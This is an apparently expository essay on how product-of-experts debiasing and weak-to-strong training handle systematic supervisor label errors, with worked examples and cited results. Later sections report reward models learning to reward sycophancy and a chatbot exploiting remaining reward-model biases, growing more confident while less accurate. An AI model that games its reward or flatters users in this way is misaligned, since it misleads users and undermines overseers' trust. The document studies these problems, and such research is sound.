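# Supervisor errors that a bias-only model misses, and whether stronger students learn them

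## How product-of-experts training removes a known error from a supervisor's labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and it usually learns to do this from labeled examples. The supervisor is the source of the labels, such as an expert, a crowd worker or another model. The student is the model that trains on them. Some of the supervisor's mistakes are random, and these partly cancel over many examples. Others are systematic, which means that a pattern in the input predicts them. Because the pattern recurs, a student that fits the labels well can learn the error along with the task.

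In 2019, two groups working on language understanding published nearly the same method for a related problem. They trained a "bias-only" model to predict the labels from the suspected pattern alone. They then trained the main model in combination with it, so that learning the same pattern would barely reduce the main model's training loss. The method works on errors that somebody has already identified. It is much less clear what happens to errors the bias-only model misses, or whether the protection weakens as students become more capable. Both depend on how the combination works.

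### A grader who favours long essays

Essay marking is an everyday example. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 English essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Trained raters at ETS, which runs the TOEFL language test, had scored each essay from 0 to 5 for its organisation, ideas and accuracy of English. The students' measured proficiency and background variables such as country and gender together explained 38% of the variance in the scores. Adding word count raised that to 62%.

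Only some of those 24 points are error, and these data are not enough to determine how many. Length is partly evidence of quality, because an argument takes words to develop, and more proficient students did write longer essays (the correlation was 0.36). The proficiency measure also left out some aspects of quality, including vocabulary and grammar.

Software trained on such marks can inherit the preference for length. Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found in *Beyond Essay Length* that an early version of ETS's automatic scorer explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length already predicted; a later version depended on length less. Jeon and Strube (2021) raised the same concern about neural scorers in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had GPT and Llama models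 grade essays without training them on the human marks. The models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than human graders did, and longer essays with small language errors lower. This fits the idea that some of the reward for length comes from the human labels and not from the task, although neither set of scores is a true measure of the essays' quality.

The arithmetic below is for a cruder grader who marks essays only "good" or "poor" and marks 95% of long essays "good", including many that are poor.

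### Weak supervisors and strong students

A student may be better equipped to judge essays than the grader who labels them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built an experiment around that situation at OpenAI. Their concern was that people will eventually have to supervise models whose work they cannot reliably check, and they let a small model stand in for the people:

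1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, then use its predictions on fresh examples as "weak labels".
2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for comparison.

Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student from step 2 is more accurate than its supervisor. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

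$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student's accuracy is 75%, PGR is 0.5. PGR doesn't show how many of the student's errors are copied from the supervisor. In this example, the student makes 25 errors per hundred items, and these could all be copies of the supervisor's 40 errors or mostly new ones.

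Burns and colleagues noted that plain training on weak labels pushes a student to reproduce its supervisor's errors, but that a strong pretrained model may already represent the task well and need the labels only to bring out what it knows. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, where a model learns to score chatbot answers.

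Later methods have done better on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a chat-preference task with a four-billion-parameter student. Two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods by hand and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents that proposed and ran their own experiments reached 0.97 in five days.

### Training in a product with the bias-only model

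The debiasing method comes from outside this line of work. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) aimed to stop models from relying on superficial patterns in their training data. Its procedure works as follows for the essay grader.

1. Fit a bias-only model to the grader's labels, with the word count as its only input.
2. Freeze it.
3. For each training essay, add the bias-only model's log-probability for each label to the student's, and renormalize.
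4. Compute the loss of this combined prediction against the grader's label, and update the student alone.
5. At test time, discard the bias-only model and use the student by itself.

Even a very crude bias-only model can predict much of the variation in labels. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a finding that word count and its square alone explain 53% of the variance in human essay ratings.

If $p_i$ is the student's probability distribution over the labels for example $i$ and $b_i$ the bias-only model's, the combined prediction is

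$$\hat p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i).$$

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, hence the name "product of experts" (PoE). Suppose the grader has marked a long, weak essay "good". The bias-only model gives "good" a probability of 0.95, and the student, based on the content, gives it 0.3. The products are 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 for "good" and 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for "poor", which renormalize to 0.89 and 0.11. The loss on the label is −log 0.89, or about 0.12. If the student were trained alone, the same prediction would have a loss of −log 0.3, or about 1.2. PoE training therefore lets the student keep its sound prediction with about a tenth of the loss.

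Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic reason for multiplying. Split the input $x$ into $x^b$, the features that carry the bias, and $x^{-b}$, everything else. Assume that the two are independent given the label $c$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(c \mid x) &\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) \\
&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c) \\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}.
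\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is Bayes' rule, the second uses the independence assumption, and the third applies Bayes' rule again. The goal is to estimate $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, a prediction free of the bias. Training a model to do this directly is usually impossible, because the bias can't be cut out of the text. Instead, the bias-only model estimates $p(c \mid x^b)$, and training the product of the two models' predictions to match $p(c \mid x)$ encourages the student to estimate $p(c \mid x^{-b})$.

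Clark and colleagues drop the $p(c)$ in the denominator for reasons specific to their datasets, such as the classes being equally common. If a grader passed 80% of all essays, the classes would not be equally common, and the student would have to compensate for the missing factor by lowering its log-odds for "good" by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4, on every essay.

The independence assumption is more serious, and Clark and colleagues tested what happens without it. They used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They added a token to the start of each hypothesis to hint at the right label, and the bias-only model predicted the label from that token. The token was random at test time. When the token depended only on the label, PoE training raised test accuracy from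 69.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained without the hint.

Clark and colleagues then made the hint reliable in only 80% of the examples and marked those examples with a second token, which the bias-only model did not use. PoE reached 71.9%, again compared with 78.9%. The student had learned from the marker when the bias-only model would be wrong, and it subtracted that model's contribution in advance. On examples with an unreliable hint, it gave the hinted class 22.5% probability, where an unbiased model would give 33%. A variant in which the student also learns how heavily to weight the bias-only model on each example reached 75.8%, recovering most of the loss. On some other datasets, that variant pushed the weight towards zero, which removed the protection, until they added a penalty to discourage this.

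He, Zha and Wang (2019) arrived at the same rule at the same time in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. The residual is the part of the labels that the biased classifier leaves unexplained, and the main model is trained to fit it. They too add the two models' scores, freeze the biased one, assume independence given the label, and keep only the main model at test time. They also show that the training objective splits into the ordinary log-likelihood and a term that penalizes the main model for putting probability on the same classes as the biased classifier.

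### What the bias-only model does to the gradient

Training adjusts a student by following the gradient of its loss, so the size of the gradient on an example measures how hard that example's label pulls. For two classes the calculation is short. Let $m$ be the student's logit, its log-odds for the positive label, and $w$ the bias-only model's. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 3 means a probability of about 95%. With $\sigma$ for the function that turns logits into probabilities, the PoE loss on an example labelled positive is

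$$L = -\log \sigma(m + w), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right| = 1 - \sigma(m + w).$$

*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses a small general-purpose network in place of a hand-built bias-only model and describes three regimes. The table gives the pull in each regime for an undecided student ($m = 0$) and for one that already favours the label ($m = 3$).

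| Bias-only model | $w$ | Pull at $m = 0$ | Pull at $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Certain and incorrect | −3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Product-of-experts training is the same as ordinary training on examples where the bias-only model is uncertain. If the bias-only model confidently predicts the label, the example has almost no effect on the student. If it confidently predicts a different label, the gradient toward the given label is still half its maximum size, even when the student is already 95% sure of that label.

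The grader's long essays show why product-of-experts training removes the incentive to learn length. Of every hundred, 95 are labelled "good" and 5 "poor", and the bias-only model gives all of them $w = 3$. For an undecided student, each "good" label pushes upwards with a force of 0.05 and each "poor" label pushes downwards with a force of 0.95. The totals, 95 × 0.05 and 5 × 0.95, are equal, so length by itself gives the student no net push. The student can still learn from whatever distinguishes the long essays marked good from those marked poor, which is ideally their quality. The forces cancel only if the bias-only model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A model that put the share of "good" labels at 80% would leave part of the length effect for the student to learn.

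### Correct labels with a shortcut, and labels that are wrong

"Correct" in the table means that the bias-only model agrees with the label, which was close to agreeing with the truth in the work that produced the method. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI, reports that four more annotators judged about 10% of the dataset's pairs and that only about 2% of these ended without a consensus. MNLI's development and test examples went through the same check, according to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). The training labels did not all go through it, so some are surely wrong, but the shortcut did not make them wrong. He and colleagues write, "It is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label." They explain that crowd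 workers had to write a sentence that contradicted a given one, and often just negated it to save time. "Not" therefore became a good predictor of "contradiction", but the pairs labelled as contradictions really were contradictions.

In the grader's case, by contrast, a long, poor essay marked "good" has a false label. The bias-only model predicts that label, which puts it in the "certain and correct" row. PoE training then reduces the false label's influence on the student but does not supply the true label, so the student's judgment of that essay has to come from other examples or from its pretraining. Sanh and colleagues could use what they call gold labels to identify their weak model's errors, but a student trained by a weak supervisor has no such labels.

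Debiasing on correct labels usually lowers accuracy on data like the training data, where the shortcut still works. In the MNLI test with the simple hint, PoE lowered this accuracy from 86.5% to 81.3%. When the labels are wrong, removing the error can raise true accuracy on the same data while lowering agreement with the supervisor. A developer who checks the student against held-out labels from the same supervisor would see only the drop in agreement, not any gain in accuracy.

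The derivation by Clark and colleagues also assumes that the bias is independent of the rest of the content given the label, which is harder to justify for essay grading. In MNLI, workers wrote a sentence to fit a given label, so it is at least plausible that, once the label was set, their choice of "not" had little to do with the rest of the content. A grader reads the essay first, and both quality and length raise the mark. Among essays with the same mark, the longer ones therefore tend to be of lower quality, even if length and quality are unrelated across essays in general.

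Data from Fleckenstein and colleagues could be an example of this. They gave 84 trainee teachers essays chosen so that expert scores were equal across lengths, and the trainees rated the short essays higher, with an average of 3.11, against 2.70 for the long ones. If the expert scores were biased in favor of long essays, unbiased trainees would produce the same result. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge this reading but think it more likely that the trainees undervalued length.

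A different assumption brings the product back. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, consider a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased against certain groups. They assume that the observed label probabilities are the closest possible to the true ones, in the sense of KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), given a certain amount of bias. It follows that

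$$y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x)\cdot \exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(x,y)\Big),$$

where each $c_k$ expresses one kind of bias and $\lambda_k$ its strength. The observed labels are the true ones multiplied by a bias factor. If a bias-only model supplied exactly that factor, a student that fitted the product perfectly would recover the true label probabilities, with no need for independence.

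The ordinary bias-only model fits the probability of the label given length, which reflects both the grader's error and whatever length indicates about quality. Dividing all of it out removes real evidence from the student's training along with the error. Jiang and Nachum avoid this by using outside knowledge. They train a classifier, check whether it meets a fairness condition (say, equal rates of positive predictions across groups), adjust the $\lambda_k$, reweight the examples and train again. For essays, the equivalent outside knowledge would be how often long essays ought to pass.

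Such knowledge is scarce when the supervisor is a weak model. Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong learning a particularly difficult debiasing problem because the bias is unknown. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, also distinguish learning from a weak teacher's labels from the usual dataset-bias setting. Those labels can pick up a misleading correlation from the data the teacher trained on and from the data it labels. In their theory and experiments, the student's gain over the teacher tends to shrink as the two datasets' shares of minority-group examples diverge.

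Wen and colleagues' agents found a method that corrects the supervisor's wrong labels. It estimates how the supervisor's error rates vary with features of each example, then combines that estimate with the strong model's own predictions. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute this to weak preference signals from the base model.

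Debiasing relies on giving extra weight to examples the biased model fails to predict, and wrong labels undermine this step. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) shows this for methods that reweight examples instead of multiplying predictions. One such method weights each example by the biased model's loss on the given label, divided by the sum of the biased and debiased models' losses. The biased model fails to predict both useful exceptions to the shortcut and labelling mistakes, so both get high weights. The PoE gradient has the same property. At $w = -3$, the gradient for an undecided student has magnitude 0.95, whether the grader rightly praised a good short essay or praised a bad one for some reason unrelated to length.

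## The argument that errors the bias-only model misses pass to the student

A bias-only model that sees only the word count can't predict mistakes unrelated to length. Systematic supervisor error that the bias-only model doesn't predict is called residual error. In product-of-experts training, the student can lower its loss by learning either the truth or the residual error, because both help predict the supervisor's labels and the bias-only model supplies neither. A subtle error may be too hard for a small student to represent but not for a larger one. If the larger student learns it, debiasing removes only part of the error it picked up from the supervisor.

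### What an unrestricted student converges to

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, work out which student fits the product best. Take a single input $x$, and let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the supervisor gives it the label $y$. If $\hat p$ is the combined prediction, the expected loss on this input is

$$-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log \hat p(y \mid x),$$

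which has its minimum where $\hat p(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$. A student with no limit on what it can represent can reach that minimum on every input, whatever the bias-only model predicts, as long as none of the predicted probabilities is zero. The combined prediction is proportional to the student's prediction times the bias-only model's prediction $b(y \mid x)$. At the minimum, the student's own prediction is therefore

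$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)}.$$

With two classes, the division becomes a subtraction of log-odds:

$$m^*(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{poor} \mid x)} - w(x).$$

The student learns everything that predicts the supervisor's label, except what the bias-only model already predicts. The formula does not include the true label.

To see what happens to residual error, compare two essays, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of the same length. The bias-only model gives them the same $w$, which cancels:

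$$m^*(x_1) - m^*(x_2) = \log\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x_1)}{P(\text{poor} \mid x_1)} - \log\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x_2)}{P(\text{poor} \mid x_2)}.$$

The right-hand side is the difference that a student would learn in ordinary training, without debiasing. Among essays of equal length, the debiased student therefore reproduces all the supervisor's preferences, including the mistaken ones. This step doesn't assume independence, which matters only for whether the division removes the right amount of the length effect. In the marker experiment by Clark and colleagues, the division removed too much.

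Xiong and colleagues find the same optimum for the version by He and colleagues, and for a method that weights each training example by the inverse of the probability the bias-only model assigns to its label. This result does not hold for the variant in which the student learns how heavily to weight the bias-only model.

### An example with three cues

Suppose a supervisor approves half of the answers it sees to factual questions and rejects the rest, and three cues predict its decisions. Evidence supports 80% of the answers it approves and 20% of those it rejects, a likelihood ratio of 4. Long answers make up 75% of those it approves and 25% of those it rejects, a ratio of 3. Answers that fit a popular misconception make up 90% of those it approves and 10% of those it rejects, a ratio of 9. When a cue points towards rejection, its ratio is replaced by the reciprocal.

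The cues are independent given the supervisor's label, and the two labels are equally common, so the odds of approval are the product of the three ratios. For a long, false answer that fits the misconception, they are

$$\tfrac14 \times 3 \times 9 = 6.75,$$

a probability of 0.87. A student that recognizes all three cues will learn to approve such an answer with that probability. A length-only model predicts approval of long answers with odds of 3. Dividing by 3 leaves odds of 2.25, and the debiased student approves with probability 0.69.

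A weaker student might judge the evidence just as well but be unable to recognize the misconception. For the same answer, it learns odds of ¼ × 3, or a probability of 0.43, which debiasing lowers to 0.20. The table also includes short answers of the same kind, for which length favours rejection.

| False answer that fits the misconception | Student | Approval after ordinary training | Approval after PoE training |
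|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Recognizes the misconception | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Long | Does not recognize it | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Short | Recognizes the misconception | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Short | Does not recognize it | 0.08 | 0.20 |

PoE training makes the strong student worse on the short answer. The supervisor's bias against short answers had been offsetting its misconception, and once training removes the effect of length, the misconception outweighs the evidence. The weaker student also becomes more likely to approve the short answer, but only to the level the evidence warrants by the supervisor's own standards.

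The loss can cancel the benefit of having a strong student. If the evidence always points to the truth, the supervisor is right on 80% of answers. When a probability above one half counts as approval, the strong student after ordinary training errs only where length and the misconception both point away from the truth. This happens on 15.5% of answers, so its accuracy is 84.5%. After PoE training, it errs wherever the misconception points away from the truth, which is on 90% of the answers the supervisor gets wrong and 10% of the others, or 26% of the total. Accuracy falls to 74%, below the supervisor's, and the performance gap recovered goes from 0.23 to −0.30. The error imitation rate, which is the share of the supervisor's wrong labels that the student repeats, rises from 67.5% to 90%. The weaker student is right on every answer, with or without debiasing.

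These results come from the choice of ratios. The misconception outweighs the evidence alone (9 against 4) but not evidence and length together (9 against 12). If the bias-only model had predicted the misconception and missed length, the remaining ratio would have been 3 against 4, and the strong student would have been right every time. Under these assumptions, the strong student's accuracy depends heavily on which error the bias-only model misses.

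Reward models that score an answer through a written rubric are a close parallel to the two students. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits such a model to preferences from Gemma, a Google language model that judged answers by the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they believe, but the rubric had an item for sycophancy and the fitted model rewarded it. *From Constitutions to Control* also argues that a reward model has less capacity to learn a bias from the labels if the bias depends on information the rubric does not represent.

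### Removing less or leaving more

The claim that PoE protects stronger students less can mean that it removes a smaller amount of their error or that it leaves more error behind. In the example, only the second is true. On the long answer, PoE subtracts log 3, about 1.1, from the log-odds of both students. This removes all the error the weaker student has learned. The stronger student has learned log 3 from length and log 9 from the misconception, 3.3 in all, so PoE removes only a third of its error.

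The distinction is easy to miss in an experiment. The same log 3 change moves the weaker student's probability by 0.23 and the stronger student's by 0.18, because probabilities move less near 1. It doesn't change the stronger student's decision on this answer, which that student approves both before and after. A plot of the gain from debiasing against student size could therefore show the gain shrinking even though the method did exactly the same thing at every size. The distinction also determines what needs fixing. The training objective would need repair if PoE removed less from stronger students, but if PoE leaves more in them, the objective is sound and the bias-only model needs to cover more of the supervisor's errors.

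In the example, error can fall before it rises as capacity grows. Suppose we include a still weaker student that recognizes neither the evidence nor the misconception and judges answers by length alone. It approves the long false answer with probability 0.75 after ordinary training and 0.50 after PoE training. From weakest to strongest, the three debiased students then approve the answer with probabilities 0.50, 0.20 and 0.69. Error falls when the student becomes able to read the evidence, and rises when it can also learn the misconception. In a real student both abilities may improve together, so the argument depends on which grows faster.

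### Wrong labels that length does not predict

The formula describes the result of training, but the gradients during training also differ between residual errors and errors that the bias-only model covers. PoE training shrinks the student's updates on examples that the bias-only model predicts accurately, as *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) also notes. Updates toward a wrong label therefore shrink only if the bias-only model predicts that wrong label.

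Suppose an undecided student, with a logit of 0, is trained on two false answers that the supervisor approved because of the misconception, one long and one short. In ordinary training, each label pulls the student's logit upwards with a force of 0.5. In PoE training, the long answer has $w = \log 3$, which reduces the pull to 0.25, and the short one has $w = -\log 3$, which raises it to 0.75. The wrong label that length does not predict therefore pulls three times as hard as the wrong label that length predicts. Prior knowledge does not prevent this. If the student starts out fairly sure that the short answer is false, with a logit of −2, the pull is 0.96, compared with 0.88 in ordinary training. This is the "certain and incorrect" regime that Sanh and colleagues describe. They rely on such examples for the student to learn something better than the shortcut, and this works when the labels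 are correct.

With PoE, the student starts learning the misconception somewhat more slowly than in ordinary training, because the labels that pull harder are also rarer. Of every 1,000 answers that fit the misconception, the supervisor approves 900, of which 675 are long and 225 short. For an undecided student, the total pull from the approved answers minus the pull from the 100 rejected ones is 300, compared with 400 in ordinary training. But the net pull reaches zero only when the student has learned the full log 9, the same point that ordinary training would reach.

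### When the bias-only model misjudges the error it covers

So far the length-only model has been well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose instead that it gave long answers a 60% chance of approval when the supervisor approves 75% of them. Dividing by odds of 1.5 instead of 3 would leave a factor of 2 in the student, which would approve the long false answer with probability 0.82. If the model were overconfident and gave 90%, the division would overcorrect, and the student would approve the long answer with probability 0.43 and the short one with 0.87. This bias is as large as the original but favors short answers. Residual error can therefore come from a cue that the developer has already identified.

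Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems about such misjudgements. Both assume an optimal student, two balanced classes, and biases that are independent of the rest of the input given the label. The first theorem shows that once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a threshold, further error makes the debiased student less likely to give the answer that the legitimate features support. The threshold is lower when the legitimate features leave the answer uncertain, as they often do in language tasks.

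Under their second theorem, the student departs from the supervisor's most likely label if and only if the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than the supervisor does given the full input. In the example, the supervisor approves the long false answer with probability 0.87 and the length-only model predicts approval with probability 0.75, so the student keeps the error. The supervisor rejects the short false answer with probability 0.57, but the length-only model predicts rejection with probability 0.75, so the student switches from correctly rejecting the answer to wrongly approving it. A second error that pushes in the same direction as the first raises the supervisor's probability for the wrong label, which makes that label harder for debiasing to overturn.

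To test how much calibration matters, Xiong and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on two tasks. In FEVER, the model checks a claim against evidence, and the bias-only model reads only the claim. The other task was MNLI, with HANS as the test set. The sentence pairs in HANS share most of their words, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment fails on half of them. The researchers corrected the bias-only models in two ways. Temperature scaling makes all predictions more or less confident by one common factor, and Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible correction. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

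| Test set and bias-only model | Ordinary training | PoE | PoE, temperature scaling | PoE, Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1, claim only | 56.5 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2, claim only | 63.9 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 69.1 |
| HANS, features of shared words | 61.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| HANS, BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 61.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 70.7 |

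Calibration error fell in the same order. On FEVER, it fell from 7.1 to 6.2 with temperature scaling and to 1.7 with Dirichlet calibration. For the shared-word model, it fell from 9.8 to 7.7 and 4.5, respectively. On FEVER version 1, the better-calibrated model added almost as much again as uncalibrated PoE had gained, and on version 2 it added more than uncalibrated PoE had gained. The HANS gains are less certain because results varied by about three points between runs.

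Calibration may not explain all of the improvement, because the Dirichlet method also made the bias-only models more accurate. It raised the shared-word model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it can't change which label a model ranks first, and its gains were between 0.5 and 1.3 points. In image classification, the improvements were inconsistent. The accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fits the second theorem better. Calibration raised it for the two overconfident bias-only models and lowered it slightly for an underconfident one that read only the hypothesis.

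These datasets have mostly correct labels, so the experiments don't show a false belief passing from supervisor to student. They do support the division formula, in that the debiased student's accuracy depended on what the bias-only model got wrong.

### Removing one shortcut of two

The example also predicts what should happen when training data contain two shortcuts and a method removes one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this situation. A network must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks, in composite images. The background, such as an alley or a forest road, matches the type of car in 95% of training images. So does an object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow. The two matches are independent given the type of car, as in the three-cue example.

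They then tried four debiasing methods that require each training image to be labeled with the value of the shortcut, and gave them labels only for the background. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy on each kind of test image and accuracy on data like the training data.

| Training method | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
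|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| DI | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| SUBG | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| DFR | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |

All four methods reduced the harm from a misleading background but increased the harm from a misleading object. When Li and colleagues supplied labels for the object instead, the pattern reversed, and the drop caused by a misleading background grew from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2 points.

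Li and colleagues describe this as amplified reliance on the other shortcut, but the arithmetic of the example produces the same pattern with no change in reliance. Under ordinary training, a normal background helps the network resist a misleading object. Removing the background's influence removes that help, just as the short false answer lost the protection of the length bias. When both cues mislead, the background does harm, so removing its influence should help, and all eight combinations of method and shortcut did reduce the drop on those images. With DI and SUBG, which nearly eliminated the background's effect, the drop from a misleading object was almost the same whether or not the background also misled. A network that had only moved its reliance from one cue to the other would have no obvious reason to improve on images where both mislead. Some amplification may also have occurred,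 since these figures can't separate a heavier weight on the object from poorer recognition of the car.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves the offsetting account for a linear model with independent cues. The paper uses a different remedy, editing the training images so that a shortcut becomes random, but for logistic regression with unlimited data the resulting weights are those of the three-cue example. Shortcuts that the edits cover get zero weight, and the others keep their full log-odds. Removing one shortcut can never make the worst group of inputs worse, but it turns another group from right to wrong whenever that group's margin was positive and no larger than the shortcut's weight. The short false answer meets this condition, since its margin was log(4 × 3/9), about 0.29, and length had a weight of 1.1. Alavi also shows that partial coverage is enough exactly when the evidence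 outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined.

Deep networks behaved much the same way. Alavi trained one to tell cats from dogs in small images with four artificial shortcuts, and 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy had the predicted sign. With eight shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four misled, so removing some shortcuts did not protect the network against the rest. The effect was smaller for a pretrained network on photographs of birds. Covering the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only a watermark misled. It also raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, so a developer who cares most about that group would still choose to debias.

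Some methods try to find the shortcut automatically by treating the predictions of a briefly trained network as the bias. This comes close to using a weak general-purpose network as the bias-only model, and what that network misses depends on when its training stops. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the ordinary UrbanCars network mostly predicted the background. When a method called EIIL used this network as its reference, the background drop fell to 4.2 points, but the object drop grew to 24.7. With a reference network from the second epoch, the background drop was 21.5 points and the object drop was 6.8.

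Li and colleagues did not test PoE, and both their labels and Alavi's were correct. Their results are relevant to residual error only because the arithmetic is shared. They also suggest why developers might overlook the problem. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids particular known shortcuts. It adds that removing these shortcuts can lead the model to exploit others.

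Reward models add a further stage, because developers then train a chatbot to score well on them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that subtracting a reward model's linear dependence on one feature leaves its measured dependence on the others unchanged. A chatbot in training can then exploit those other features. When they penalized length while training a three-billion-parameter Llama model, its answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens on average. Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Sycophancy did not change significantly with the penalty, so not every remaining bias grew.

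A developer who knows about an error may still be unable to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models that favour answers agreeing with the user. A simple linear correction could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss.

### What the argument takes for granted

Xiong and colleagues' optimum describes a student that knows $P(y \mid x)$ for every input, which takes unlimited data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same idealization in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when they trace how raters' preference for agreement enters a learned reward. They analyse the reward that best fits the whole population of preferences, setting aside finite data and limited capacity. A real student sees only a sample, and may never learn an error that appears in few of its examples.

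The student must also have enough capacity to fit the error. The example stipulates that one student can recognize the misconception and the other can't. Shapira and colleagues cite several findings that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, as it would if larger models learned more of their raters' errors. But larger models could also have become sycophantic in pretraining, before any rater saw their answers.

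The formula does not account for pretraining. With unlimited data and training to convergence, what the student learned in pretraining makes no difference. In practice, fine-tuning is often short, and a strong pretrained model may already be fairly accurate about which answers are true. The optimum then shows which way the labels push the student, but not how far the student moves before training stops.

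## The argument that stronger students copy fewer supervisor errors

If a pretrained student can already tell true answers from false ones, it only needs the supervisor's labels to learn what the task is. To copy the supervisor's mistakes, the student would have to learn an extra pattern from those labels. On this view, a more capable student copies fewer mistakes, which leaves less for a bias-only model to remove.

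Pretraining can make this difference because real training stops short of the product-of-experts optimum. Suppose two students both recognize the misconception in the three-cue example, and training would eventually bring both to log-odds of 0.8 in favour of approving a false answer that fits it. The stronger student starts at −3, fairly sure that the answer is false, and the weaker one starts at −1. After training has covered 60% of the distance to 0.8, the stronger student is at −0.7 and still rejects the answer, while the weaker one is at 0.1 and approves it. After 80%, both approve it. The stronger student's advantage depends on how far training goes, and it would shrink if stronger students also learned faster from the labels.

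### Agreement on the items the supervisor got wrong

Burns and colleagues measured copying directly in 2023. Their supervisors and students came from one family of pretrained language models, which shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They converted 22 language datasets to questions with two possible answers, then recorded how often each student agreed with its supervisor on the test items the supervisor got right and on those it got wrong. Each question has only one wrong answer, so the rate of agreement on the items the supervisor got wrong is the error imitation rate.

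After plain fine-tuning, overall agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Such a student must be repeating some mistakes, since it agrees with its supervisor on more items than the supervisor got right. If $a$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $s$ the student's accuracy and $g$ their overall agreement, the error imitation rate on two-way questions is

$$e = \frac12 + \frac{g - s}{2(1 - a)}.$$

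If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 80% accurate and they agree on 85% of examples, the student repeats 58% of the supervisor's errors. The student repeats fewer than half of them only when agreement is lower than the student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues achieved this in a handful of settings by adding the loss term that encourages confident predictions.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on items the supervisors got wrong. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels and were trained without early stopping. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

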